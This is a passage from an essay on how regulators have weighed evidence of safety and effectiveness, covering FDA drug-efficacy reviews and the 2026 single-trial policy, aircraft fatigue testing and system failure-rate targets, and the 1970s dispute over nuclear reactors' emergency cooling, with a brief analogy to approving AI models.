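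The last 2% is still unfinished. In May 2026 FDA published its final decision on a group of pills combining oestrogen and androgen, in a case whose docket number dates from 1976. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists five proceedings that remain open, including one on amphetamines and one on extended-release nitroglycerin taken by mouth. Companies may keep selling these drugs until the proceedings end. For old products, the 1962 law partly restored the advantage companies had under the 60-day rule, because a drug stayed on sale until the agency decided.

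The review also affected products that FDA had never approved. These outnumbered the approved drugs and had entered the market on the grounds that they were identical or similar to them. If an approved drug failed the review, its copies had to leave the market as well.

### Reputation as evidence

Panalba, made by the Upjohn Company, combined two antibiotics, tetracycline and novobiocin. Doctors had prescribed it widely since 1957. The Academy's experts rated it ineffective as a fixed combination because there was no good evidence that adding novobiocin helped patients already getting tetracycline. Novobiocin also had serious side effects. FDA moved to take Panalba off the market.

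Upjohn argued that the drug's long commercial success and its acceptance by so many doctors were substantial evidence that it worked. A federal appeals court ruled in *Upjohn v. Finch* (1970) that popularity with doctors did not by itself meet the 1962 law's definition of substantial evidence. It also ruled that FDA could withdraw approval without first holding a hearing, because Upjohn had offered no adequate and well-controlled studies.

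The Supreme Court took up the matter in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973). FDA had withdrawn approval of the company's drug Lutrexin, used for premature labour and some other gynaecological conditions, without a hearing. The Court upheld FDA's definition of a controlled study and its power to refuse a hearing to a company that plainly had no such studies. The justices noted Congress's concern that doctors' beliefs about a drug, no matter how fervently held, were "treacherous" evidence. Hynson still got a hearing, because the Court thought the company had submitted enough to deserve one.

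The Court also closed a loophole in the law's definition of a "new drug", which left out products that experts generally recognised as safe and effective. A company might have used a good reputation to avoid the test. The justices held that general recognition of effectiveness had to rest on the same kind of studies that FDA would require for approval.

Doctors had seen thousands of patients take the drugs, but they had no comparison. A doctor who prescribes Panalba for an infection sees most patients recover and never sees how the same patients would have done on tetracycline alone. Testimonials from ten thousand such doctors still don't supply that comparison. The rulings also helped FDA finish 98% of the review by 1984, which it could hardly have done if every company had been entitled to a full hearing on the strength of doctors' testimonials.

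### What the rule cost

Because proving efficacy takes time and money, some useful drugs may never reach patients. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this loss in 1973 in the Journal of Political Economy. He used data from before the law to model how the number of new drugs each year depended on the size and growth of the market. The model predicted that companies would introduce about 40 new drugs each year after 1962, but they introduced about 16.

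Peltzman put a value on the missing drugs by estimating how much more buyers would have been willing to pay for them than they would have had to pay. He weighed this against the money the law saved people from wasting on useless drugs. He inferred the waste from sales. If many new drugs before 1962 had been worthless, he reasoned, doctors would have found out and stopped prescribing them, and expert buyers such as hospitals would have avoided them from the start. He saw little sign of either. He concluded that the law had cost consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their prescription drugs.

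Other economists challenged these estimates, among them Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins in the same journal in 1975. The estimate of waste looks weakest because it assumes that doctors can tell from experience which drugs work, and the DESI review gives good reason to doubt this. Doctors prescribed Panalba for more than a decade, and by FDA's final count a third of the drugs from that period lacked adequate proof that they worked. If doctors don't notice that a drug is useless, its sales won't fall, and Peltzman's method won't detect the waste.

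The decline in new drugs is harder to dismiss, though its cause is less clear. The number of new drugs peaked in the late 1950s and was already falling before Congress acted. FDA officials also argued that important new drugs were arriving about as often as before and that most of the decline was in minor ones. To separate the effect of the law from a general slowdown, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which at the time reviewed new drugs for safety but did not demand the same proof of efficacy. They reported in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that American regulation contributed to the drop after 1962 but accounted for much less than all of it.

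The argument about delay went on for two decades. FDA says it faded after 1992, when Congress let the agency charge companies fees for reviewing their applications and the agency committed to review targets in return. Much of the delay may therefore have come from a shortage of reviewers rather than from the requirement for proof.

It remains hard to weigh the harm of approving bad drugs against the harm of delaying good ones, because only the first has identifiable victims, whose families can testify before Congress. Nobody celebrates an official for approving a drug quickly, whereas Kelsey became famous for refusing to approve one, so FDA's staff have reason to be more cautious than patients might want.

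### One trial or two

In 1997 Congress amended the definition so that FDA could accept one adequate and well-controlled study together with "confirmatory evidence", if it judged that these were enough. Two trials remained the usual expectation, but more than half of the 49 new medicines that came to market in 2020 had a single pivotal trial (one that a company relies on to prove efficacy), according to BioPharma Dive. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined every novel drug that FDA approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one.

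FDA's leaders then set out to make this official. In 2025 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, described a "plausible mechanism pathway" for treatments tailored to individual patients, such as gene editing for a very rare disorder. Because randomised trials may be impossible for these treatments, a company could instead show that it understood the biology, that the treatment had hit its target and that the patient had improved. Prasad and Makary announced a much broader change in February 2026 in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). FDA would by default ask for one trial plus confirmatory evidence for new products generally.

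Requiring two successful trials makes it less likely that a useless drug will pass by luck. By convention, a trial succeeds if a useless drug would produce a result at least as good no more than 2.5% of the time. Out of 10,000 useless drugs, about 250 would therefore pass one trial by luck, and only about 6 of those would pass a second. Prasad and Makary accept this arithmetic but argue that it applies when companies test substances more or less blindly. Today, they say, researchers often know how a drug acts and can watch its effects on the body, so few candidates are inert. They also estimate that a pivotal trial costs between $30 million and $150 million.

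How much a second trial matters depends on how many of the candidate drugs work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and that a working drug passes a trial 90% of the time and a useless one 2.5% of the time. If each drug has one trial, 90 working drugs and 22 or 23 useless ones will pass, so a fifth of the successes will be false. Requiring each drug to pass two trials cuts false successes to less than 1% but also rejects nine more working drugs. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs work, however, a single trial keeps false successes below 3%. One trial may therefore be enough for a new member of a proven class of drugs, but that looks much more doubtful in Alzheimer's disease, where almost every candidate has failed.

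Prasad and Makary are right that two bad trials prove little. If both compare the new drug with an outdated treatment, both can succeed for the same wrong reason. They hope that reviewers with only one trial to examine will examine it better. That may happen, but a second trial by different doctors in different hospitals can expose errors that nobody reading the first would spot. Their example of a drug whose benefit needed no second trial is imatinib, a leukaemia drug so effective that its arrival shows up in national death rates. Most new drugs are far less effective, and a second trial is most useful for those with modest benefits.

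Critics objected to both the policy and how FDA announced it. Patricia Zettler, an expert on FDA law, told STAT that people already criticised the agency for accepting single trials too often (*FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*). Legal experts also said it was unclear whether FDA could set aside the two-trial standard altogether. Former senior FDA officials raised concerns about announcing such a change in a journal article (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

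In June 2026 FDA put the idea through its ordinary procedure, issuing draft guidance and taking public comment until 22 September. The guidance is more demanding than the article suggests. A company with only one trial should have either strong confirmatory evidence, normally from controlled trials of related drugs or in related diseases, or a trial that is highly persuasive by itself. For a trial to suffice by itself, FDA expects it to include a broad range of patients at several sites, measure an outcome that plainly matters to them, such as death or irreversible harm, and produce consistent results across subgroups. The agency may ask for a stricter threshold than 2.5% if there was little prior reason to expect the drug to work, and may accept a looser one in some other cases.

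The guidance is not binding and does not change the statute. The company must still prove that its drug works, but a change of default can shift part of the burden of proof. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies used to have to justify leaving it out.

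How firmly FDA will hold to the new default is uncertain. Makary resigned in 2026, and in July RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reported that Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, had partly retreated from policies Makary had announced in journals. In her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026), Representative Diana DeGette said she had asked FDA about policies it announced in journals, and FDA replied that those announcements were not guidance and did not communicate its policy. She did not say which announcements she had asked about. Diamantas is now leaving too, and Sara Brenner is taking over as acting commissioner, according to BioPharma Dive's *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (2026).

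### How far medicines resemble mitigations

A company sells a drug for its claimed benefits, while an oil company installs a fire pump because its platform is dangerous. Both rely on a claim that a measure will have a certain effect under certain conditions. Some medicines are also mitigations themselves, such as a vaccine, which benefits a healthy child only by making a future harm less likely.

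The FDA's reasoning before 1962 also applies to safety measures. The agency argued that a worthless drug can kill by taking the place of one that works. People can likewise die because they rely on a safety measure that doesn't work. For example, a platform manager who trusts the fire pumps may keep producing when he would otherwise have shut down.

Refusing approval has different effects in the two cases. If FDA turns down an unproven drug, the patient goes without it and is no worse off than before. But if an inspector turned down an unproven fire pump and did nothing else, the platform would keep running with even less protection, so the inspector also needs the power to stop the platform. A law that required proof of effect for mitigations, as drug law does for drugs, would therefore need to make permission to operate the dangerous product depend on that proof. The same applies to proposals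 for approving AI models as FDA approves drugs.

Trials also need many more participants when the outcome they measure is rare. Suppose half of all patients recover without a drug and 60% recover with it. A trial with about 500 patients in each group has a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If a measure instead halves a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, a trial needs about 63,000 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the effect. Researchers can sometimes run trials that large. In the American polio vaccine trial of 1954, they gave about 200,000 children the vaccine and a similar number a placebo. The rate of paralytic polio was 16 per 100,000 in the vaccinated group and 57 per 100,000 in the placebo group. There are far too few nuclear reactors to test a safety measure in a trial of this size.

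Patients also respond to a drug separately, whereas copies of one machine or program may all fail together. Most diseases do not change in response to a trial, but someone who wants to get past a safeguard can study it and try again, so the safeguard may become less effective after approval even if nobody alters it. Bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics pose a similar problem in medicine, but for most drugs a good trial stays informative for decades.

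When the outcome that matters is too rare or too slow to measure, drug companies may use a surrogate, a measurement meant to predict that outcome. FDA approved imatinib in 2001 based on patients' blood counts. The agency accepts a surrogate only if the company can justify the link between the measurement and how patients feel, function or survive, and for ordinary approval that link must be well established. Most tests of mitigations also measure a surrogate, such as the flow from a fire pump, so they too need separate evidence that it predicts the real outcome.

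## Aircraft: from strength tests to calculated failure rates, 1954–1988

A type certificate is a government's approval of an aircraft design. The maker must show that the design meets published safety rules before airlines may carry passengers in it, and each aircraft built to the design also needs its own certificate of airworthiness. The United States issued its first type certificate in 1927, eleven years before it required evidence of safety from drug companies. The push for certification came from aviation companies rather than from any single disaster. They had asked Congress for safety rules because they thought flying would stay a small business until the public trusted it.

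Many of the early rules were prescriptive. In the early 1950s the American rulebook, *Airplane Airworthiness; Transport Categories*, required at least an inch between the propeller tips and the rest of the aircraft. An older code, quoted in the magazine Vertical, required makers to guard chain sprockets so that the chain could not jam.

Makers also had to show that the structure was strong enough. A high-flying airliner must keep its cabin at a higher pressure than the air outside. Around 1950, British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent stretching, and makers had to design it to hold together up to twice the working pressure, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). Like the water test for boilers, such a pressure test could not show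 how long the cabin would stay strong.

In Britain the Air Registration Board judged the evidence. It wrote the technical rules, examined designs and advised the minister on whether to issue a certificate. Aircraft makers, airlines and insurers each had four seats on the Board. The makers' own inspectors did most of the detailed checking, and the Board's staff supervised them.

### The Comet and its misleading test

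On 2 May 1952 the Comet, built by the British company de Havilland, became the first jet airliner to carry passengers on a scheduled service. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. Its cabin pressure exceeded the outside pressure by about 8¼ pounds per square inch, roughly 50% more than usual.

A cabin that swells slightly on every flight can fail from metal fatigue, in which repeated loads start and enlarge a crack even though no single load would break the metal. When de Havilland designed the Comet, no rule required a fatigue test of the cabin. The company made the cabin stronger than it had to be and tested two large sections to twice the working pressure. Its engineers and the Air Registration Board believed that a cabin undamaged by such a test would not fail from fatigue in normal use.

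By the middle of 1952 engineers had begun to doubt this, and in June 1953 the Board proposed that makers should pressurise a test cabin 15,000 times. De Havilland pressurised the front section from its strength tests about 16,000 more times. The skin failed at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles, including 2,000 earlier ones. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, so the margin looked ample.

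On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet services, and a committee from the airline, the maker and the Board investigated and decided that fire was the most likely cause. It also considered fatigue in the wings, but de Havilland's designers still believed the 18,000 cycles had ruled out fatigue in the cabin, so the misleading test hampered the investigation too. The Board's chairman told the minister that the modifications covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Comets returned to service on 23 March. On 8 April another one broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the minister withdrew the certificates of the whole fleet.

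Between the two accidents, nobody knew why the first Comet had failed, and officials treated the lack of an explanation as a reason to let the type keep flying. The minister left the certificates in force, and his advisers saw no justification for special restrictions. Lord Cohen, the judge who led the inquiry, blamed nobody for this, because no country made a practice of grounding a whole type after one unexplained accident. Although De Havilland had needed to prove its case to get a certificate, the burden of proof then fell on anyone who wanted to withdraw it.

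Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre at Farnborough, then submerged the cabin of a complete Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out of it to imitate flights. They also bent the wings up and down to imitate gusts. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a rupture would do little further damage, whereas a cabin full of air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb. This Comet had made 1,230 pressurised flights in service. After 1,830 more simulated flights in the tank, its cabin split at the corner of a window. The total of 3,060 was about a sixth of what de Havilland's test section had survived. An Italian fishing boat later brought up a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof with signs of fatigue beside a window for a radio aerial. That aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900.

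De Havilland's test was misleading because the company had previously pressurized the test section to twice the working pressure. This permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, which lowered the stress there in every later cycle. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, explains in *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* that this strength test had made the section more resistant to fatigue than any Comet in service. The test section was also incomplete, and the stiff bulkhead closing its open end was close to the windows, which may have changed the stress around them.

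Even with a better specimen, the test would have measured the life of only one cabin, because all 18,000 cycles were applied to a single section. Cabins built to the same drawings do not last equally long, and the inquiry accepted that at high stress the strongest may survive at least nine times as many cycles as the weakest. A cabin that failed at 18,000 cycles could therefore have belonged to a group whose weakest member would fail at 2,000.

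Both lost aircraft had also passed a pressure test shortly before they broke up. Engineers had pressurised the Elba aircraft to 11 pounds per square inch, a third above its working pressure, two months earlier. The Naples aircraft had passed the same test in February.

From 1956 Britain required makers to run a fatigue test on a complete cabin that they had not already used for strength tests. The Comet did not return to airline service until 1958, in a new version, and the grounding gave rival makers a chance to sell their own jets. De Havilland had lost most of its lead because of an error in a fatigue test, so makers had a commercial reason to want tests that would find fatigue faults.

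The Comet was a safe-life design, which means that the maker estimates how many flights a part can make before fatigue becomes likely and retires the part before then. The method depends on an accurate estimate. Boeing and other makers preferred fail-safe structure, in which several members share a load so that the others can carry it if one breaks. American rules at the time required what remained of the structure after a break to carry 80% of the greatest load expected in service, raised by 15% to allow for the jolt of the break, or 92% in total. The maker therefore had to show that the aircraft could survive the loss of a part, instead of predicting when the part would crack.

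### Finding a crack before it kills

On 14 May 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter of the British airline Dan-Air was about to land at Lusaka, Zambia, when the right half of its tailplane came off. All six people on board died. The tailplane had a fail-safe design. Fatigue had broken one member of its rear spar, the beam that carries much of the load, and the rest of the structure held for a time. But the airline's inspections were not suited to finding the crack, and eventually the rest gave way too. Inspectors then found cracks in the same spar on 38 other 707s.

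A fail-safe structure works only if someone finds the first failure before a second occurs. The rules had covered how much load a damaged structure could carry, but not how long it could keep carrying that load or who would notice the damage.

In 1978 American rules adopted damage tolerance. *Design & certification approach* (Alderliesten, 2011) defines this as the structure's ability to carry the expected loads despite damage until somebody detects and repairs it. The maker must assume that flaws exist from the first day. For each part whose failure could destroy the aircraft, it must work out how fast a crack will grow and how long the crack can get before the part is too weak. It must then set inspections that will find the crack before it reaches that length.

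Suppose inspectors can detect a crack once it is 5 millimetres long, and the crack then takes 12,000 flights to reach a dangerous length. Inspecting every 4,000 flights gives them three chances to find it. If each inspection finds the crack nine times in ten, all three will miss it about once in 1,000 cases. But if a layer of sealant hides the crack, all three may miss it, as inspectors at Brockton missed the crack hidden in the boiler's lap joint. The maker therefore needs evidence about the inspection method as well as the metal. Where cracks would grow too fast for inspection to work, the maker must use a safe life instead. Alderliesten notes that a safe life is now allowed only for landing gear and its attachments.

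The Lusaka crash probably sped up this change more than it started it. In 1969, a wing had come off an American F-111 military aircraft after only about 100 flight hours because of a manufacturing flaw in a steel part. By the time of the Lusaka crash, the US Air Force had already begun to require its suppliers to assume that parts contained such flaws.

The 1978 rule applied to new designs, but airlines kept flying thousands of older aircraft, for which makers and regulators drew up extra inspection programmes. In April 1988 an 18-foot section of the cabin tore off an older Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant. Small cracks at many neighbouring rivets had joined up. The usual calculation followed one crack through sound metal, so it could badly overestimate the time left before failure when the surrounding metal had also cracked. The FAA (1998) later moved to require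 enough full-scale fatigue testing to ensure that widespread cracking would not begin within an aircraft's design life.

### Demonstrations with a pass mark

Engineers can stage the accidents that some safety measures are meant for. Regulators can then specify the accident and set a pass mark without estimating how often it will happen. A 2022 draft of the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* explains that so many circumstances can lead to an evacuation that nobody can calculate its probability. For emergency slides and lighting, the FAA therefore requires particular features or demonstrations of reliability instead.

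The best-known test is the 90-second evacuation. For an airliner with more than 44 passenger seats, the maker must show that a full load of passengers and crew can reach the ground within 90 seconds. They must do this in darkness, using no more than half of the emergency exits, with bags and blankets strewn in the aisles. At least 40% of the passengers must be women and at least 35% must be over 50. The Airbus A380 passed in 2006, when 873 people got out in 78 seconds.

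One pass is weak statistical evidence because, by the formula for clean trials, a failure rate as high as 95% remains plausible. The recorded time is more informative than the pass alone, because a design that takes 60 seconds has a larger margin than one that takes 89. The test is best at comparing designs and at exposing a blocked aisle or a slide that opens too slowly. It is much less reliable for predicting how many people would survive a crash, because the volunteers know there is no fire and the cabin has no smoke.

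To test for bird strikes, engineers fire dead birds from a gas gun at parts of the aircraft. The aircraft must be able to complete its flight after hitting a 4-pound bird at cruising speed, and the tail must withstand an 8-pound one. Current rules also require engines to keep at least 75% of their thrust after taking in several medium-sized birds. Passing these tests shows only that the aircraft can withstand birds up to the weights tested. The Airbus that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 had lost thrust in both engines after hitting Canada geese that weighed about 8 pounds, twice as much as the largest bird in the engines' certification test.

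In the blade-off test, an explosive charge cuts a fan blade loose while the engine runs at its highest permitted speed. The casing must contain the damage, the engine must not catch fire, and its mountings must hold for at least 15 seconds unless the damage shuts the engine down sooner. Makers cannot repeat the test hundreds of times because it wrecks a very expensive engine, so they choose the blade whose loss would do the most harm. Passing this test is much stronger evidence of safety than many hours of trouble-free running.

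### One failure in a billion hours

A demonstration cannot show that an aircraft's electrical or control systems will almost never fail. This mattered less in early aircraft, where most systems were simple and separate, and the failure of one rarely affected another. As Vertical recounts, that changed in the early 1960s with automatic landing. Airlines wanted to land in fog, when pilots might not see the runway in time to take over. The equipment had so many connections to other systems that inspectors could no longer judge it by a list of required parts. Regulators instead began to write goal-setting rules, which specified a level of safety.

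Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing, had many more systems of this kind. British regulators needed a figure for how rarely they should fail. The appendix to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its 2024 guidance on system safety, sets out how they reached one:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Roughly a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. All such failures together should therefore cause fewer than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
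3. Adding up every possible failure to check this total was impractical. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share of the total. That is 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion.

A failure condition here means an effect on the aircraft, such as losing all instruments while flying in cloud, whatever combination of faults causes it.

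Each of these figures is rough. Vertical starts from four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, takes a tenth of that, and then treats one accident in 10 million hours as an improvement to aim for. The figure of 100 conditions was an assumption. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours flies 60 million hours in total, so a condition exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of occurring. But 100 conditions, all at the limit, would cause about six accidents in that fleet. In its 2022 draft, the FAA says these values are not accident-rate goals and that it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

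The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and set it out more fully in a 1988 circular, *System Design and Analysis*. The circular sorts failure conditions by severity and requires the more severe ones to be less likely. Minor ones, such as a change of flight plan, may be probable. Major ones, which seriously reduce safety margins, must be improbable. Catastrophic ones, which would prevent a safe landing, must be "extremely improbable", meaning a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less.

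No test programme can confirm a figure that low. By the 3/n rule, 95% confidence in a failure rate below one in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to reach that total. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years, and the maker seeks certification before the fleet exists. The circular makes a similar point about relying on any single device, whose record without a failure "may be extensive, but it can never be enough".

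### The fault tree and shared causes

The maker therefore has to base its argument on the parts, which fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. One common method is the fault tree, which begins with the catastrophe and works down to the failures that could cause it. If any one of several rare failures would be enough to cause the catastrophe, the engineer adds their probabilities. The engineer multiplies the probabilities of failures that have to happen together, provided that they are independent.

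A hypothetical aircraft would crash if it lost all three of its hydraulic systems, which use pressurized fluid to move the control surfaces. In an hour of flight, each system has a 6 in 100,000 chance of losing its pump and a 4 in 100,000 chance of a serious leak.

- One system fails: 0.00006 + 0.00004 = 10⁻⁴
- All three fail: 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹²

This is 1,000 times better than the target. But each system fails about once in 10,000 hours, so an airline with a modest fleet would see enough failures to check that rate.

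The chance of losing all three systems is higher if one is a standby that can fail without anyone noticing. If mechanics check the standby every 1,000 hours, it will be out of action about 5% of the time, and the chance of losing all three in an hour rises to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which still meets the target. If they check it only every 4,000 hours, the chance is nearly 2 × 10⁻⁹, which misses the target. The proof therefore depends on the maintenance schedule. The 1988 circular lets makers rely on such checks, but not as a substitute for a warning light where a reliable one is practical.

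A shared cause of failure affects the calculation far more. Suppose one hydraulic failure in 1,000 comes from something that also disables the other two systems, such as a fire. The chance of losing all three is then at least 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, which is 100 times the target. To stay within the target, no more than about one failure in 100,000 may have a shared cause. Confirming that from experience would take 300,000 failures in a row with no shared cause. At one failure per 10,000 hours, a system would have to run for 3 billion hours to produce that many. Using a fault tree therefore still requires an unobtainable amount of evidence, now about whether the systems fail independently.

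In July 1989, a disc in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The crew had no procedure for losing all three, because the designers had considered such a failure too unlikely to need one. The pilots steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing. More than 100 of the 296 people on board died.

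Engineers look for such causes in several ways, which the FAA groups under common cause analysis. They go through the aircraft zone by zone and check how a leak or loose part could affect nearby equipment. They trace the effects of outside events, such as a burst tyre, lightning or a bird strike, across all systems at once. They also look for errors that could affect every copy of a part, such as a mistake in its design or maintenance instructions. The remedies are often physical, such as running pipes along different routes or using different kinds of pump. But nobody can calculate the chance that engineers have overlooked a cause.

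For this reason, the calculation has never been enough on its own. In its 1988 circular, the FAA describes numerical analysis as support for engineering judgment. It also tells designers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however reliable, and to make sure that the aircraft can still land. A manufacturer can't avoid this by calculating that a critical bolt breaks only once in 10 billion hours. The FAA later made the principle explicit in the regulation with *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

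### Why software has no failure rate

Software does not wear out, but a program with a mistake in it will fail whenever the conditions that trigger the mistake arise. It may run perfectly for years before then. The 1988 circular stated that nobody could tell how many errors, or what kinds, remained in a program after testing, and it therefore excluded software from its methods of calculation.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out the full case in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Testing a program as a whole would take the same 3 billion hours. Even 10,000 computers running in parallel would need 34 years without a failure, with inputs that match those of real flights. Extrapolating from the rate at which testers find and fix errors does not help either, because failures at such low rates take far too long to observe.

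The remaining option was redundancy, which had worked for hydraulics. Three computers running the same program will all make the same mistake, so an engineer might ask three teams to write separate programs and let the majority decide. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Separate programs may still be safer than one, but the maker can't multiply their failure rates to get the combined rate, and Butler and Finelli concluded that no feasible experiment could measure how independent the errors were at the level of reliability aviation requires.

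Regulators instead accepted evidence about how the developer had written the software. The 1988 circular cited DO-178A, a standard from the industry body RTCA, which called for more rigour where an error could do more harm. Under this standard and its successors, the developer writes down the software's requirements, traces each piece of code to one of them, and tests the code against them. For the most critical software, the tests must exercise every part of the program's logic. Reviewers check the records at each stage.

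This is reasonable evidence that the developer made few mistakes in turning requirements into code. It is weaker evidence that the requirements were right. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software largely did what its specification said. The evidence also does not measure how often the software will fail, so a fault tree for a computer-controlled system usually contains failure rates for the processors, sensors and wiring but none for the program. When a maker reports that such a system will fail less than once in a billion hours, the figure leaves out mistakes in the software.

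## Nuclear reactors: the dispute over emergency cooling, 1966–1988

Nobody can break the largest pipe of a commercial nuclear reactor to see whether its emergency cooling works, the way an engine maker can blow a fan blade off a real engine. In the late 1960s, American regulators licensed reactors whose safety depended on that cooling, based mostly on calculations and small experiments. In the early 1970s they began to demand much better evidence, although no commercial reactor had suffered such a pipe break.

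In an ordinary American power reactor, water flows past thousands of thin zirconium-alloy tubes, called cladding, that hold the uranium fuel. If a large pipe breaks, the hot water flashes into steam and rushes out in less than a minute, a process called the blowdown. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay in the fuel still gives off heat, at first about 6% or 7% of the reactor's full output. Without water, this heat is enough to melt the fuel.

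An emergency core cooling system has to get water back into the reactor. Typically, pressurised tanks empty into the reactor and pumps then keep the water coming. The water must arrive quickly because the fuel's zirconium cladding reacts with steam when it gets very hot, which produces more heat, releases hydrogen and makes the cladding brittle. Brittle cladding can shatter when cold water hits it, and water can't flow properly through a heap of broken fuel.

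### The last line of defence

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted nuclear power and regulated it. It had long relied on the containment, the strong building around a reactor, to hold in radioactive material even if the fuel melted. By the mid-1960s companies were ordering much larger reactors, which produced more decay heat. Reactor makers did not enlarge the containment in proportion, according to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. Experts feared that a molten core could burn through its steel vessel and the concrete floor below. If it could, public safety depended on the emergency cooling to keep the core from melting.

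The AEC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, raised the problem in 1966 when they reviewed two planned reactors, Dresden III in Illinois and Indian Point II in New York. The makers had no proven way to contain a molten core, so they offered better emergency cooling. The committee accepted both plants but drafted a letter calling for stronger protection and more research. The AEC's commissioners asked the committee to withhold the letter because they thought it might mislead the public, and set up a task force instead, according to a longer study by the NRC's historian.

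Besides its chairman, William Ergen, the task force had six members from industry and five from laboratories and institutes that the AEC funded. In October 1967 it reported, on the basis of small laboratory experiments, that existing emergency cooling deserved "sufficient reliance". Ergen and a minority of his colleagues had complained that many of the conclusions were judgments rather than facts. The AEC published the report with a press release that gave no hint of its contents.

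The AEC hoped to get better evidence from the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small experimental reactor in Idaho in which engineers would deliberately cause a loss of coolant. They planned to start tests with nuclear fuel in 1971, but poor management, a redesign, stricter quality rules and tight budgets delayed them for years. The AEC also moved money to the safety of breeder reactors, a new type that it badly wanted to build, and cut safety research on ordinary reactors from more than $30 million a year to about $23 million. Government budget officials asked why the AEC needed more research on reactors that it was already licensing as safe. The reactor makers also insisted that they had enough information, and thought the AEC should pay for any further research it wanted.

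### The nine-inch core

In November and December 1970, engineers in Idaho ran four tests on a small model of a reactor's cooling system. Its core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and they heated it with electricity instead of nuclear fuel. They let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked it, and about 90% flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

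The AEC pointed out that the model was a poor copy of a real reactor. It had one cooling loop instead of the two to four in commercial reactors, so the water had fewer routes to the core and was more likely to leave through the break. That is a good reason not to conclude that real systems would fail, but the engineers had expected the water to cool this model, and their surprise cast doubt on the methods companies used to predict what would happen in full-size reactors. The AEC's objection would also weaken the evidence from successful small-scale tests, which the 1967 task force had relied on. One scientist who worked on the tests said they felt fairly sure they could flood a real core but could not put a number on the margin of safety.

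In experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, researchers found that the cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Makers had claimed that it would hold as long as it stayed below 2,700°F. The cladding could also swell far more than industry tests had indicated, which might block the flow of water.

The AEC was slow to follow up on the Idaho results. When its staff looked into them in early 1971, they learned that researchers had taken the model apart to build a better one, that there was no money to put it back together, and that eight of the twelve people on the supporting work were about to lose their jobs.

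### Interim rules and a public hearing

At first the AEC kept the tests secret from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. Two committee members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho, and the Washington Post reported it on its front page in May 1971.

In June the AEC issued interim criteria, before its own experts had finished studying the problem. Companies had to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F after a pipe break and that no more than 1% of it would react with water or steam. Because of the Idaho tests, they also had to assume that all emergency water injected during the blowdown would be lost. Some reactors had to run at lower power to comply, including two in Florida where the estimated cut was 7% or 8%.

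The AEC was in a hurry because it had more than 50 applications under review and parts of the country were short of electricity. It wanted to reassure the boards that decided on individual licences. But in July the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group from Cambridge, Massachusetts, published a report concluding that emergency cooling was likely to fail. Oak Ridge's head of nuclear safety told the AEC privately that his staff doubted that the 2,300°F limit would always keep cladding from becoming brittle. In December the board for Indian Point II announced that it had too little information to grant a licence.

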